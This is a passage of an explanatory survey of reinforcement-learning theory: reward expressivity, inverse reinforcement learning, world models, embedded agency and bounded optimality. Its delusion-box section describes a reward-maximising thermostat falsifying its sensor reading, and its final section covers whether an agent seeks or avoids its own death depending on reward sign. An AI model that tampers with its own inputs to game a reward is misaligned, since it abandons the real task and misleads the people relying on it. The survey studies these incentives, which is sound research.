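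Other attitudes to risk violate independence. In a paradox described by the economist Maurice Allais, many people prefer a certain $1 million to a lottery with an 89% chance of $1 million, a 10% chance of $5 million and a 1% chance of nothing. But the same people prefer a 10% chance of $5 million to an 11% chance of $1 million. Within each pair, the two options share an 89% chance of the same outcome, which is $1 million in the first pair and nothing in the second. By independence, the shared part shouldn't affect the choice. *Three Dogmas* cites this paradox as the reason reward can't express risk-sensitive goals.

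Bowling and colleagues attribute the problem in their own example to a different condition, temporal indifference. An agent first receives a reward of 0 or 1 by chance, then chooses a second reward of 0 or 1. Suppose its goal is a high average total with little variation, scored as the average minus three times the variance. If it always chooses 1, its total is 1 or 2, with an average of 1.5 and a variance of 0.25, for a score of 0.75. If it chooses the opposite of what it first received, its total is always 1, for a score of 1. The better policy depends on a reward the agent has already received, and Bowling and colleagues propose adding that information to the state.

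With that addition, a reward for choosing the opposite does select the right policy. But the goal also violates independence, and memory can't fix that. A guaranteed total of 2 scores higher than a guaranteed total of 1. If we mix each equally with a guaranteed total of 1, the first becomes an even chance of 1 or 2 and scores 0.75, while the second still scores 1, so the ranking reverses. With memory, a reward can therefore select the best policy in this environment, but it can't rank every lottery correctly.

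### The same button in both rooms

Some goals cannot be expressed by a Markov reward, even when they involve neither chance nor incomparable values. *On the Expressivity of Markov Reward* (Abel, Dabney and colleagues, 2021) considers a designer who wants a reward that makes a learning agent carry out a given task. The task can be a set of acceptable policies, in which case the reward must make all of them optimal and every other policy worse.

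Suppose Bob alternates between two rooms, whatever he does, and presses a red or a blue button in each. Alice wants him to press the same colour in both rooms and doesn't mind which. (In the original example, the acceptable policies take *different* actions in the two states, but swapping the button labels in one room turns one task into the other.)

Let R₁(x) be the reward for pressing colour x in room 1, and R₂(y) the reward for pressing y in room 2. If Bob starts in room 1 and discounts each later step by γ, his policy has the value

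V(x, y) = (R₁(x) + γR₂(y)) / (1 − γ²).

Each of the four rewards appears once in the two matching policies together, and once in the two mixed ones. Therefore

V(red, red) + V(blue, blue) = V(red, blue) + V(blue, red).

If both matching policies were better than both mixed ones, the left side would be larger than the right. No choice of rewards can make that happen. If Alice rewards Bob only for pressing red, "red, red" ranks first, but "red, blue" ranks above "blue, blue". If she rewards every press equally, all four policies tie. Abel and colleagues prove that changing the discount or the way Bob moves between rooms doesn't help either.

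*On the Limitations of Markovian Rewards* (2024) gives the general rule. A Markov reward determines a list of best actions for each state, and a policy is optimal exactly when it always chooses from those lists. If red and blue are both on the list in each room, the reward can't forbid choosing red in one room and blue in another. For the same reason, no Markov reward can express "always move in the same direction" on a grid, or make it uniquely optimal to play rock, paper and scissors with equal probability.

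The button task violates temporal indifference. If Bob presses red in room 1, pressing red in room 2 is better than pressing blue, but if he presses blue first, blue is better in room 2. Under temporal indifference, the first press can only shrink the difference between the later options, not change which one is better.

A small amount of memory solves the problem. We add the last button pressed to the state, then give Bob a reward of 1 whenever he presses the same colour again. Both matching policies receive 1 at every step after the first, and both mixed policies receive nothing. This reward is Markov because it depends only on the larger state and the current action. *On The Expressivity of Objective-Specification Formalisms in Reinforcement Learning* (2023) proves that *reward machines*, which combine a reward with a finite-state memory, can express an ordering of the same form that no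 Markov reward can express.

One bit of memory is enough here, but a task such as "press red and blue equally often" requires a counter with no upper limit. Abel and colleagues focus on Markov rewards partly because the number of possible histories grows so quickly that a reward based on them may be a poor target for learning.

They also tested how often a suitable reward exists by drawing 200 random sets of acceptable policies for each setting, in small environments that usually had four states and three actions. In nearly every setting, some sets had no Markov reward, and such sets became more common as the acceptable policies became less alike. Random sets of policies are not a sample of the goals people have, so we can't infer from these proportions how often a real designer would run into the problem. Their algorithm is still useful because, for a known environment, it finds a suitable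 reward or establishes that none exists, in time polynomial in the size of the problem.

The result also depends on what it means to express a task. Suppose Alice wants Bob to press red in at least one room. If the three acceptable policies must tie for the highest reward, the equation above implies that "blue, blue" ties with them. But if they only have to earn more than "blue, blue", rewarding each red press is enough.

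Another of their counterexamples concerns behaviour that never occurs. For example, no reward can favour the working thermostat over the one stuck on "heat" in a room that never gets warm enough to tell them apart. Bowling and colleagues don't count this against the reward hypothesis, because they define a goal as a ranking of histories. Wanting a thermostat that *would* switch off in a warm room is a preference about policies, which their definition leaves out.

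### Whether reward is enough for intelligence

In *Reward is enough*, Silver, Singh and colleagues (2021) propose that intelligence and its associated abilities "can be understood as subserving the maximisation of reward", a claim that is easy to confuse with the reward hypothesis. A squirrel that minimises its hunger, for example, needs perception to identify good nuts, memory to find the ones it buried, and some social skill to mislead thieves. They argue that maximising almost any simple reward in a sufficiently complex world would require similar abilities.

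The two claims are largely independent. The squirrel argument requires only one suitable reward, so it could hold even if many goals could not be expressed as rewards. Rewards might also be able to express every goal even if pursuing them did not produce general intelligence. Silver and colleagues point out that a designer can induce any particular behaviour by rewarding it directly, and that their hypothesis is stronger because the abilities have to arise without being rewarded themselves.

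"Reward is enough" uses AlphaZero as its main example. The program learned Go from a reward of +1 for a win, −1 for a loss, and 0 at every earlier step. It discovered new openings and learned to play safely when ahead, although it received no separate reward for either. This supports the idea that one reward can produce varied skills, but these were all skills at Go. It is a conjecture that one reward could produce every ability in a richer world.

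In *Scalar reward is not enough*, Vamplew, Smith and colleagues (2022) reply to Silver and colleagues, objecting to their assumption that reward is a single number. Silver and colleagues hold that one number can represent weighted combinations of objectives and different attitudes to risk, and they regard methods that keep objectives separate as solutions for special cases.

A weighted sum of objectives cannot always select the option a designer wants. Suppose a taxi company scores three driving styles for safety and speed as (10, 0), (0, 10) and (4, 4), and wants the balanced one. If the weights add up to 1, the balanced style gets 4, while at least one of the extreme styles gets 5 or more. A single reward equal to the lower of the two scores would select the balanced style. If the scores build up over a journey, however, calculating that reward requires a record of both totals. One number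 can therefore be enough if the designer can specify exactly how the objectives combine and supply any memory the rule needs.

Bowling and colleagues report a 2022 proof by Miura that Markov rewards made of several numbers can express tasks that no single-number Markov reward can. They add that these tasks all violate at least one of the five conditions, so whether a reward needs to express them depends on whether we accept the conditions.

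*Three Dogmas* lists the reward hypothesis as one of three assumptions that have shaped reinforcement learning, but acknowledges that "dogma" is a harsh word for a productive idea. It recommends abandoning the other two assumptions and keeping this one while recognizing its limits. Designers who write down a Markov reward assume that their goal meets all five conditions, and they should check whether that assumption is appropriate. Alternatives include constraints and goals stated in logic. Ranking histories is only one way to describe goals, so even the theorem by Bowling and colleagues may not cover everything that people mean by a purpose.

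### The delusion box

Even a reward that perfectly matches a given ranking of histories may not match the state of the world, because the agent receives the reward as part of a percept. In 2011, Mark Ring and Laurent Orseau illustrated this with a *delusion box*, a device between an agent and the rest of its environment. The agent can program the box to replace incoming percepts with any others it chooses.

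Suppose a thermostat learns from rewards and earns 1 at each step when its sensor reads 20 °C. If it heats the room, the room and the reading are both at 20 °C in nine steps out of ten, so it earns an average of 0.9 per step. If it uses a box that keeps the reading at 20 °C, it earns 1 at every step, but the room cools to 10 °C. A thermostat that maximises reward therefore uses the box.

The thermostat responds correctly to the reward it was given. Its designer wanted a warm room but rewarded a temperature reading, which is a good substitute only as long as the agent can't change the reading without warming the room. Legg and Hutter kept the reward outside the agent so that the agent couldn't set it, but this doesn't help if the environment contains a device that can set the reward.

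Ring and Orseau argued that an agent that aims to bring about a particular percept, or to predict its percepts well, would use the box too. A knowledge-seeking agent has no lasting reason to use it, because it learns nothing about the world from percepts it wrote itself.

### Utility functions over histories

One way to avoid a corrupted reward is to do without rewards. In *Value Under Ignorance in Universal Artificial Intelligence*, Wyeth and Hutter let AIXI maximise a utility function over whole histories, so the environment has to supply only observations. Sums of rewards are a special case of these utility functions. A history records actions as well as percepts, so a designer could give a low score to any history in which the thermostat uses the box, but only if the designer knows in advance which actions operate the box.

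Some utility functions have no optimal policy. Suppose an agent's utility is 1 − 1/t if it first presses a button at step t, and 0 if it never does. Waiting one more step before pressing always gives a higher utility, but waiting forever gives 0, so no policy is best. Wyeth and Hutter exclude such cases by requiring the utility function to be *continuous*, which means that two histories have nearly the same utility if they agree for long enough. They prove that an optimal policy then exists.

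The generalisation raises a problem that ordinary rewards conceal. Some of the programs that AIXI considers stop producing percepts after a while, and no algorithm can identify and remove them all. Their predictions therefore leave some probability unassigned, and the agent has to decide what it means:

- On the *death* reading, the interaction ends, so the utility function must also score histories that stop.
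- On the *ignorance* reading, the program merely has nothing further to predict. Wyeth and Hutter consider an agent that then assumes the worst possible continuation. The mathematical tool for this is called the Choquet integral.

If the lowest possible reward is 0, the two readings give the same result for a sum of rewards, since the worst continuation earns 0, as a dead agent would. Otherwise they can differ. In an example from the paper, action 1 is safe and earns a reward of 1, while action 2 earns 2 but has an even chance of ending the interaction before the reward arrives. The reward at step t is weighted by 2^−t. "Always 1" has a value of 1. On the death reading, "always 2" has a value of 2/3, so the safe policy is better. On the ignorance reading, the worst continuation still earns 1 per step, because no smaller reward exists. This gives "always 2" a value of 4/3, so the risky policy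 is better.

Wyeth and Hutter don't claim to have settled which reading is right. They know of no strong argument that the unassigned probability matches a real chance of death, and they accept that ignorance alone doesn't justify assuming the worst.

### Facts that never reach the agent

A utility function over histories has a limit that no choice of function can remove. Suppose a house has a sensor in the living room and water pipes in the attic. In world 1 the attic is insulated, and in world 2 it isn't and the pipes freeze. The sensor's readings don't depend on the attic at all. For every policy π, each history h is therefore equally probable in both worlds, and so is the expected value of any function u of the history:

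Σ P(h | π, world 1) u(h) = Σ P(h | π, world 2) u(h)

If two worlds give an agent identical percepts but the pipes are intact in only one, no function of those percepts can rank that world higher. A reward included in the percepts cannot do so either, because it is the same in both worlds.

People often have goals about facts they will never observe. Someone who makes a will may want their grandchildren to be well long after they themselves have died. We can give an agent a goal like this by defining its utility over the hidden states of a POMDP. In the delusion box example, if the thermostat's utility is 1 when the *room* is at 20 °C, heating has an expected utility of 0.9 and the box has 0, so the thermostat heats the room.

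Besides a list of percepts and actions, this remedy requires a model with hidden states and a utility function that picks out the right part of that model. In Legg and Hutter's framework, an environment is only a rule for the probabilities of percepts, so the two worlds with different attics are the same environment, and the framework doesn't represent the state of the pipes. If the agent learns its own model, the model may not contain a state that corresponds to "the pipes are frozen", and even if it does, people may be unable to find it.

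The agent also needs initial probabilities that its percepts can never correct. Suppose frozen pipes would cost 50 and the agent can heat the attic for 3, which prevents the damage without changing any reading. Heating the attic is worthwhile if the agent starts with a probability of 10% for world 2, since it saves an expected 5, but not if it starts with 5%, since it then saves only 2.5. The readings are equally likely in both worlds, so by Bayes' theorem the probability stays the same however long the agent watches the sensor.

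Once we fix the model and the initial probabilities, we can turn the hidden utility back into a function of the history by scoring each history by the expected utility of the hidden state given that history. An agent that maximises this score chooses the same actions as one that maximises the hidden utility directly. The two worlds still get the same score after the same history, so this doesn't contradict the argument about them. Heating the attic scores higher because, under the model, it makes frozen pipes less likely.

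The designer may be able to observe what the agent can't. Bowling and colleagues consider a designer who sees the full state of a POMDP and rewards the agent accordingly. If the designer's preferences meet the five conditions, a reward that depends on the hidden state and the action can express those preferences. The agent then has an incentive to protect the pipes even without a model of them, but someone has to inspect the pipes in the attic. The reward also reaches the agent as a percept, so an agent with a delusion box could replace it.

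## What a policy shows about beliefs, goals and inner workings

Two systems with the same policy act alike after every history, whatever happens inside them. An observer can't tell them apart by their behavior, just as an agent can't distinguish two worlds that give it the same percepts. So even someone who knew a system's whole policy might not know how it works, what it wants or what it believes.

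### Block's table

In the 1981 paper *Psychologism and Behaviorism*, Ned Block imagined programmers writing a table of every sensible typed conversation of a limited length, such as an hour. Each time a judge types a line, the machine finds a stored conversation that begins with all the lines so far and sends the next one. The machine replies as sensibly as a person would, but Block thought it was about as intelligent as a toaster.

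If intelligence depended only on policy, a machine that looked up its replies in a table would be as intelligent as a thinker who gave the same replies. Block concluded that intelligence must also depend on how a system produces its replies. His conclusion conflicts with Legg and Hutter's measure, which gives a table the same score as the agent it copies.

One reply to Block is that nobody could build a useful machine of this kind. Suppose a judge can send any of 100 messages on each turn. A table for a conversation of five turns needs a reply to every possible sequence of messages:

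100 + 100² + 100³ + 100⁴ + 100⁵ ≈ 10 billion

At 100 bytes per reply, this table takes up about a terabyte, which fits on an ordinary disk. But each extra turn makes it about 100 times larger. A table for ten turns would fill ten billion of these disks, and one for 40 turns would contain more replies than there are atoms in the observable universe. A controller that computes its replies can use far less storage. It needs only about 270 bits to record which 40 messages it has received.

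Block was making a claim about the concept of intelligence, and an imaginary counterexample is enough to refute a definition, so his machine didn't have to be physically possible. The table's size matters more when we draw conclusions about real systems. A phone-sized device can't contain the full table, so if it can reply sensibly to any sequence of 40 messages, it must work out at least some of its replies.

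We can rarely check that a device handles every sequence, though. A million recorded conversations of 40 turns contain only 40 million replies, so a table that covered only those conversations would fit on a phone. Good replies are therefore strong evidence that a device isn't just a table only if its makers couldn't predict what the judges would type. Some useful tables are also small enough to build. Chess programs, for example, can look up the result of any endgame with seven or fewer pieces, and they search for a move in other positions. Even if we establish that a system isn't just a table, we learn only that it uses some regularity in its task. We need more evidence to conclude that it has beliefs or a goal.

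### Many goals for one policy

Inverse reinforcement learning is the study of how to infer rewards from behaviour. One of its basic problems is that a reward of zero for everything is consistent with any behaviour, because every policy is then optimal, as with a constant utility function. Abel and colleagues trace this problem to work by Stuart Russell in 1998 and by Andrew Ng and Russell in 2000. Ng and Russell avoid the zero reward by looking for the reward under which the observed policy outperforms other policies by the widest margin.

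That method assumes the system pursues its reward well, but people make systematic mistakes. Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, ask what we can infer without assuming rationality. They explain a policy π with a reward R and a *planner* p, which is any rule that turns rewards into policies. A planner can be perfectly rational, biased or completely ineffective. The pair (p, R) fits the policy if p(R) = π.

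Every reward fits every policy with some planner, because a planner can ignore the reward and always produce π. We can also reverse both parts of an explanation. Let −p be the planner that treats each reward as p would treat its negative, so that (−p)(R) = p(−R). Then

(−p)(−R) = p(R) = π.

If a rational pursuer of a reward would follow some policy, an anti-rational pursuer of the negative reward would follow it too. The reversed thermostat therefore has at least four explanations:

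| Planner | What the reward is for |
|---|---|
| Rational | Moving the room away from 20 °C |
| Anti-rational | Moving the room toward 20 °C |
| Takes the action with the highest immediate reward | Sending "off" when cold and "heat" when warm |
| Ignores the reward | Anything, or nothing |

More observation can resolve some kinds of ambiguity. A thermostat that heats a cold house might be protecting the people or the pipes, and we could find out which by moving it to a house without pipes. But Armstrong and Mindermann assume that the observer already knows the whole policy. All four explanations predict the same actions, so watching for longer can't help us choose between them.

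Not knowing a system's reward limits how well we can help it. Suppose the reward is 1 when the room is at 20 °C and −1 when it isn't, or the reverse, and we don't know which. If we keep the room at 20 °C and the reward is the reverse, we lose 2 points per step compared with the best policy. If we spend half the time at 20 °C and half away from it, we average 0 under either reward and lose 1 point per step. No policy guarantees a smaller loss. Armstrong and Mindermann apply a general version of this result, which Everitt and colleagues proved in 2017. Whatever a helper does, there is some reward for which its loss is at least half the largest possible loss.

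### Why simplicity does not settle it

Armstrong and Mindermann find that preferring simple explanations of a policy can't reliably pick out the right pair of planner and reward. They measure a pair's simplicity by its Kolmogorov complexity, as Legg and Hutter do for environments.

Reversing an explanation takes very little extra code, just a minus sign in front of the planner and another in front of the reward. For the reversed thermostat, even this small difference in length may disappear. We can describe it as a rational pursuer of the opposite of comfort or as the opposite of a rational pursuer of comfort, and each description needs one minus sign. If one program were 5 bits shorter, a weight of 2^−length would favour it by 32 to 1. But no observation could change those odds, and a different programming language might reverse them.

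The empty explanations in the last two rows of the table are also close to the simplest possible. For any planner and reward that fit the policy, applying the planner to the reward gives the policy. A short program can turn that policy into "ignore the reward and do this" or "get a reward for doing this". So if the simplest pair that fits has a complexity of L bits, the empty ones have at most L + c, where c is the length of these conversion programs.

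Armstrong and Mindermann suspect that a preference for simplicity favours the wrong explanation of human behaviour. A description that matches our judgements about human irrationality would need a lot of detail. For example, people will pay more or less for something after seeing an irrelevant number, and the effect seems stronger for chocolate than for wine. People also disagree about what is rational. In a 1974 study by Slovic and Tversky, participants gave different answers about the rational choice in the Allais paradox, and some changed their minds after hearing an argument. A reasonable explanation of someone's behaviour therefore seems to require information that isn't in their policy, which would make it more complex than the empty explanations.

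This last claim is a conjecture, because nobody has an exact definition of a "reasonable" explanation. The results about simplicity also assume a programming language in which the conversions are short. In a contrived language, the right explanation could have the shortest program.

People do often agree about what someone else wants. Armstrong and Mindermann infer from this that people share *normative assumptions*, which are beliefs about which goals are likely and what counts as roughly rational behaviour. One such assumption is that systems usually do better than chance at achieving their goals. We would make this assumption by limiting ε to values below 1/2 in Orseau and colleagues' comparison of agents with devices. Under this assumption, the reversed thermostat wants the room to be away from 20 °C. Its owner would probably call it a faulty device for keeping the room at 20 °C, but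 the owner has evidence from outside the policy, such as the instruction manual.

### Recovering a world model from choices

Beliefs are easier to infer if we already know the goal. Richens, Abel and colleagues (2025), in *General agents contain world models*, prove that if an agent is good enough at a wide range of goals, we can use its policy to calculate approximately how its environment works. They make four main assumptions:

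- The environment has finitely many states and at least two actions. The agent sees the full state and can get from any state to any other, and the probabilities never change.
- The agent receives a goal as well as a history, and it chooses its actions without randomness.
- A goal can be a sequence of subgoals, such as reaching one state and then another, or a choice between several sequences. The number of subgoals in the longest sequence is the goal's *depth*.
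- For every goal up to depth n, the agent's chance of success is at least 1 − δ times the best possible chance.

A *world model* here is an estimate of the probability of each next state, given the present state and action. Suppose we want to know the probability p that a heater will warm a cold room when a robot switches it on. We give the robot a goal that it can achieve in two ways:

- Press button A, then try the heater in a cold room ten times, with at most k successes.
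- Press button B, then try the heater in a cold room ten times, with more than k successes.

The robot's first press reveals which option it has chosen. If p is 0.7, the chance of at most 6 successes in 10 attempts is 0.35, and the chance of at most 7 is 0.62, so a perfect robot presses B when k is 6 or less and A when k is 7 or more. We estimate p by dividing the switching point, 7, by the number of attempts, which gives 0.7. The robot would switch at 7 for any p between about 0.65 and 0.74, so a more precise estimate requires more attempts. A less competent robot, with δ = 0.5, might switch anywhere from 6 to 8. Repeating the procedure for every state, action and next state gives a complete model.

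Each attempt involves two subgoals, and pressing the button is one more, so ten attempts give a depth of 21. Richens and colleagues prove that

error ≤ √(2p(1 − p) / ((n − 1)(1 − δ))).

For a perfect agent and p = 0.7, the error is at most 0.14 at depth 21 and 0.05 at depth 201. Depth can make up for a high failure rate, so an agent with δ = 0.9 at depth 2,001 has the same error limit as a perfect agent at depth 201. But the agent may know nothing about rare events. If p is 0.001, the limit at depth 201 is about 0.003, three times p, so an agent could treat the event as impossible and still meet the assumptions. For nearly perfect agents and deep goals, the error shrinks faster, in proportion to δ/√n plus a term in 1/n.

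A short-sighted agent, whose only goals concern the next step, needs to know only which action is most likely to work. If its goal is to make the room warm immediately, "heat" is the best action when it works with probability 0.9 and "off" works with probability 0.1, but also when the probabilities are 0.6 and 0.5. Richens and colleagues prove that the policy of even a perfect short-sighted agent gives no bound on any single transition probability. They consider environments in which every action has the same effect, so any choice is optimal whatever the probabilities are.

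The theorem doesn't apply to the thermostats or the chess program either, because they don't take different goals as input. The theorem also requires the agent to be trying to achieve the goals it receives. If the robot tried to fail, it would choose the less likely option each time, so it would press A even for very small values of k, and our estimate of p would be close to 0. This method of recovering beliefs therefore depends on the kind of assumption about rationality that Armstrong and Mindermann showed we can't infer from behaviour alone.

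Richens and colleagues tested a simplified version of the procedure in a randomly generated environment with 20 states and 5 actions. They trained agents on between 500 and 10,000 random steps, with ten agents for each amount of training, and estimated the transition probabilities from the agents' choices. The average errors included:

| Maximum goal depth | 500 training steps | 2,000 training steps | 10,000 training steps |
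|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.171 | 0.111 | 0.066 |
| 50 | 0.157 | 0.077 | 0.034 |
| 600 | 0.155 | 0.072 | 0.031 |

Increasing the goal depth beyond 50 helped little, probably because most of the remaining error came from the agents' own mistakes. Every agent failed completely at some goals, which violates the theorem's assumptions, but the procedure still worked well on average. All the agents had learned an explicit model and planned with it, so the experiment shows that we can extract a model from choices alone, but not that agents without an explicit model develop a hidden one.

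Richens and colleagues point out that they prove only that the policy encodes a world model, not that the agent uses one to plan. If we wrote out a very capable agent's policy as a table, with an entry for every goal and history, the same procedure would extract the same model from the table. In this sense, a machine like Block's can also contain a world model, so the theorem leaves open how a system stores it.

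Their proof also covers only environments in which the agent sees the whole state. *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (2026) extends it to agents that see only part of the state, and shows that less general agents also contain enough information for a world model.

### Near-optimal behaviour without an explicit model

AIXI chooses its actions using a mixture of possible environments. *A Model-Free Universal AI* (Kim and Lee, 2026) describes an agent called AIQI that doesn't model the environment. For each available action, it predicts how much reward it will get over the next several steps, using past histories and the rewards that followed them. It usually takes the action with the highest prediction, but occasionally acts at random. A thermostat that worked this way might predict a reward of 0.9 for "heat" and 0.4 for "off" without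 predicting the temperature.

Kim and Lee prove that, with suitable settings, AIQI's expected reward eventually stays as close as we like to the best possible. They mainly assume that AIQI's candidate predictions include the correct one for its own behaviour. In three small games, including a simplified form of poker, a computable version of AIQI also did better than an approximation of AIXI given the same computing time, because it spent no time planning. They conclude that an agent can be close to optimal in the long run without an explicit world model.

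This doesn't contradict the theorem by Richens and colleagues, who claim that a model can be calculated from the agent's policy, not that the agent stores one in a separate part. The two results also concern different tasks. AIQI pursues a single reward, so it can ignore anything that doesn't affect it. If a corridor leads at random to a blue room or a green room with the same rewards, AIQI never needs to predict which room it will enter, but an agent that might be given the goal of reaching the blue room does.

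We could give AIQI many goals by including the current goal in its percepts and rewarding it for success. If it became good at deep goals in an environment that met the theorem's conditions, we should be able to extract a world model from its policy, even though no component of AIQI was designed as one. Its random actions would complicate the extraction.

The term "world model" adds to the confusion. *An Introduction to World Models for Generalist Agents* (2026) finds that researchers use it for several things, including learned simulators and programs that generate video.

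AIQI's predictions apply to the policy that produced its data, so it can fail when it learns from another agent's behaviour. Suppose a lock gives a reward of 1 if an agent presses button 1 several times in a row. An agent that starts with any other button gets 0.3, and one that starts with button 1 but makes a later mistake gets nothing. AIQI learns about the lock from the records of a clumsy predecessor, which finished the sequence in only 15% of the attempts that began with button 1. In those records, starting with button 1 gave an average reward of 0.15, so AIQI chooses another button and gets 0.3. An agent that modelled the lock could use the model to evaluate any policy, so it could learn from the same records that pressing button 1 every time gives a reward of 1. Kim and Lee use an example of this form to prove that AIQI can fail in this way even where AIXI would succeed.

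### From agent-like behaviour to agent-like structure

John Wentworth and Alex Altair, who work on the theory of agents, ask whether a system that behaves like an agent must also be built like one. Altair calls this the *agent structure problem*. An agent-like structure has, roughly, a model of the world, a representation of a goal, and a process that uses the model to find actions that serve the goal. Wentworth approaches the question through *selection theorems*, his term for results about the kinds of structure that processes such as evolution or training tend to produce.

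Block's table shows that behaviour alone doesn't guarantee this structure. A theorem that guarantees it would need further conditions, such as a limit on the system's size and good performance in many environments. It would also need a meaningful conclusion. In 1970, Roger Conant and Ross Ashby published a theorem in "Every good regulator of a system must be a model of that system". Richens and colleagues object that it shows only that a regulator has a deterministic policy if it keeps its environment as predictable as possible, and that Conant and Ashby then interpret this policy as a model. Under that interpretation, even a policy that takes the same action in every state would count as a model, so the thermostat stuck on "heat" could be a model of its room.

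The theorem by Richens and colleagues has a more substantial conclusion, but that conclusion concerns only one of the three parts, and the table can satisfy it. AIQI poses a different problem for the idea that good behaviour requires agent-like structure. AIQI, which is not a table, performs well in a very wide range of environments, but its predictions of reward combine facts about the world with facts about its goal, and it chooses actions without searching through possible futures.

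A limit on a system's size may favour storing its goals separately from its models of the environment when the goal can change. Suppose a system has to handle any of 1,000 goals in any of 1,000 environments. If it stores the goals and environment models separately, it needs 2,000 descriptions and a planner that can combine them. If it stores a policy for each combination, it needs a million policies. This doesn't prove that every small, general system must keep the two separate, since a compact program could save space in some other way.

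## Agents that are part of their environment

Most of the formal definitions so far treat the agent and the environment as separate systems, connected only by the percepts the agent receives and the actions it takes. Researchers call this view *dualist* or *Cartesian*, after Descartes, who held that the mind is separate from the physical world. *Formalizing Embeddedness Failures in Universal Artificial Intelligence* (Wyeth and Hutter, 2025) repeats a common comparison of the agent to someone playing a video game, who watches the screen and presses buttons but isn't inside the game.

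Real agents are made of the same stuff as their surroundings. A thermostat is a piece of metal and plastic in the room that it heats. Theorists call an agent of this kind **embedded**. The two-box model leaves embeddedness out by making five assumptions:

- **A fixed boundary.** Everything belongs either to the agent or to the environment, and there is one right place to draw the line.
- **Fixed sets of percepts and actions.** The agent never gains or loses a sensor or a limb.
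- **Free computation.** The policy supplies an action after every history, however hard that action is to work out.
- **An agent that the environment can't alter.** The environment affects what the agent perceives but never changes its policy.
- **An environment that doesn't contain the agent.** Percepts depend on the agent's past actions and not on its program, and nothing in the environment has to reproduce the agent's reasoning.

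### Where the agent ends

Programs that learn to play video games often shrink the image of the screen before a neural network chooses a move. Jiang (2019), in *On Value Functions and the Agent-Environment Boundary*, points out that we can count the shrinking as part of either the agent or the environment. The program does the same thing either way, but the two descriptions have different states, so the value of each action generally differs between them.

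The same question arises if a computer runs the coin game and makes the tosses with a pseudorandom generator, whose numbers look random but follow exactly from its internal state. If the environment's state leaves out the generator, the best policy is "always guess 1", which earns 50 cents a round. If the state includes the generator, it determines every toss, so the best policy guesses correctly every time and earns a dollar a round. The player can't see the generator in either case. Jiang notes that we can redescribe any reinforcement learning problem this way, by putting all the random numbers the environment will ever need into its starting state.

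The choice of description can also change what a theorem guarantees. Jiang's smallest example has one action and two equally likely situations, A and B. The action gives a reward of 1 in A and 0 in B, so the learner averages 0.5 however we describe the problem. The learner can't tell A from B and always predicts a reward of 0.5. If we count A and B as two states, each prediction is wrong by 0.5, and a standard theorem that penalises such errors guarantees an average reward of only −0.5, which is useless because no reward is below 0. If we instead use a single state with a random reward, the prediction is exactly right and the theorem guarantees 0.5.

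Jiang repairs the theorem by restating its assumptions as averages over data that the learner could collect. This yields a guarantee of 0.5 under both descriptions, but individual states no longer have correct values. "Always guess 1" earns 50 cents a round wherever we draw the boundary, and only the *best* policy and its value change. Jiang's result therefore supports the argument by Abel and colleagues that agency depends on a frame, but only for optimal behaviour and not for what a particular policy achieves.

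A mismatch of boundaries can also make an expert useless as a teacher. Suppose a game ends with a lottery, and a player can improve the odds by playing carefully beforehand. An expert who sees the random-number generator picks the winning ticket every time and so has no reason to play carefully. A learner who can't see the generator gains nothing from copying the expert's earlier moves.

The assumption of fixed percepts and actions fails when an agent's body changes. A caterpillar gains the ability to flap wings when it becomes a butterfly. We could list "flap" among its actions from the start and say it has no effect until the wings grow. This works for a machine whose designer knows every part that anyone will ever attach. For an organism, we would have to know how its body will change over its whole life before we could write down its policy.

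### Thinking takes time

A perfect chess player would make the best move in every position and never run out of time. Russell and Subramanian argue in *Provably Bounded-Optimal Agents* that no program on an ordinary personal computer can play this way. A program could search every possible continuation to the end of the game, but the search might take 10⁵⁰ times too long, and the program would run out of time before making its first move.

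The two-box model can describe this slow program, because doing nothing can count as an action. The mistake is to assume that the machine can always carry out the perfect policy. Russell and Subramanian call a policy *feasible* for a given machine M if some program on M produces each action at the right moment. Feasibility is much stricter than computability, which only requires a program that eventually gives the right answer.

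They then define a **bounded-optimal** agent as one that runs the best program available for its machine:

l* = the program l, among those that M can run, with the highest V(l, M, E)

Here V(l, M, E) is the expected utility of running l on M in the set of environments E. A computer with 8 megabytes of program memory can hold 2^67,108,864 programs. Because this number is finite, at least one of them plays chess under tournament rules as well as any other, although nobody knows which.

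For simpler tasks, we can find the best program. Russell and Subramanian give the example of a machine that sorts letters by address and has to finish with each letter before the next one arrives. Suppose the next letter is equally likely to arrive at any moment within ten seconds. The machine has three procedures for reading an address, which take 2, 5 and 7 seconds and have qualities of 0.2, 0.5 and 0.7. When the next letter arrives, the machine uses the answer from the best procedure it has finished, if any.

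| Program | Expected quality |
|---|---|
| 2-second procedure only | 0.16 |
| 5-second procedure only | 0.25 |
| 7-second procedure only | 0.21 |
| All three, from fastest to slowest | 0.25 |

The most accurate procedure finishes in time for only 30% of letters, so it isn't the best program. If the machine always had exactly eight seconds, the 7-second procedure would be best.

Limits on computation can also change which behaviour is rational. In the **prisoner's dilemma**, two players each choose to cooperate or defect. Whatever the other does, each does better by defecting, but both prefer mutual cooperation to mutual defection. If players with unlimited computation play a known number of rounds, their only equilibrium is to defect throughout. Russell and Subramanian cite a theorem by Neyman that a mostly cooperative equilibrium exists if the players are finite-state machines with few enough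 states relative to the number of rounds.

Bounded optimality is not a universal standard, because a program that is optimal on one computer can be poor on a faster one. Russell and Subramanian reduce this dependence with an *asymptotic* version, which is weaker and ignores constant differences in speed. Bounded optimality also rates whole programs rather than single actions, so an optimal chess program may still make a blunder that another minute of search would have prevented. The machine M remains outside the environment E, so although time passes while M computes, nothing in E can damage it.

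### Damage and death

A policy specifies an action after every history, including one in which someone has just damaged the thermostat. If the damage only cuts the wire to the heater, the two-box model works, because the thermostat still sends "heat" and the command has no effect. But the policy has no action to describe if the damage destroys the circuit that chooses the command.

*Death and Suicide in Universal Artificial Intelligence* (Martin, Everitt and Hutter, 2016) offers a partial solution by representing death as the end of percepts. It treats unassigned probability as the probability of death, as in *Value Under Ignorance in Universal Artificial Intelligence*. If the probabilities of the possible next percepts add up to only 0.9, the agent has a 0.1 chance of dying at this step. If it dies, no percept arrives, so the policy never has to supply another action.

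Martin and colleagues prove that an agent that maximises reward treats this kind of death exactly like a state in which it receives a reward of 0 forever. Whether it seeks or avoids death therefore depends on the sign of its rewards. If one button earns 0.6 at every step and another destroys the agent, the agent presses the first. If we subtract 1 from every reward, the first button earns −0.4 at every step but death still counts as 0, so the agent destroys itself. In an environment without death, subtracting the same amount from every reward wouldn't change which policy is best. Martin and colleagues tentatively suggest that designers could use negative rewards to make a dangerously capable AI system destroy itself, but they concede that such a system would pose risks of its own.

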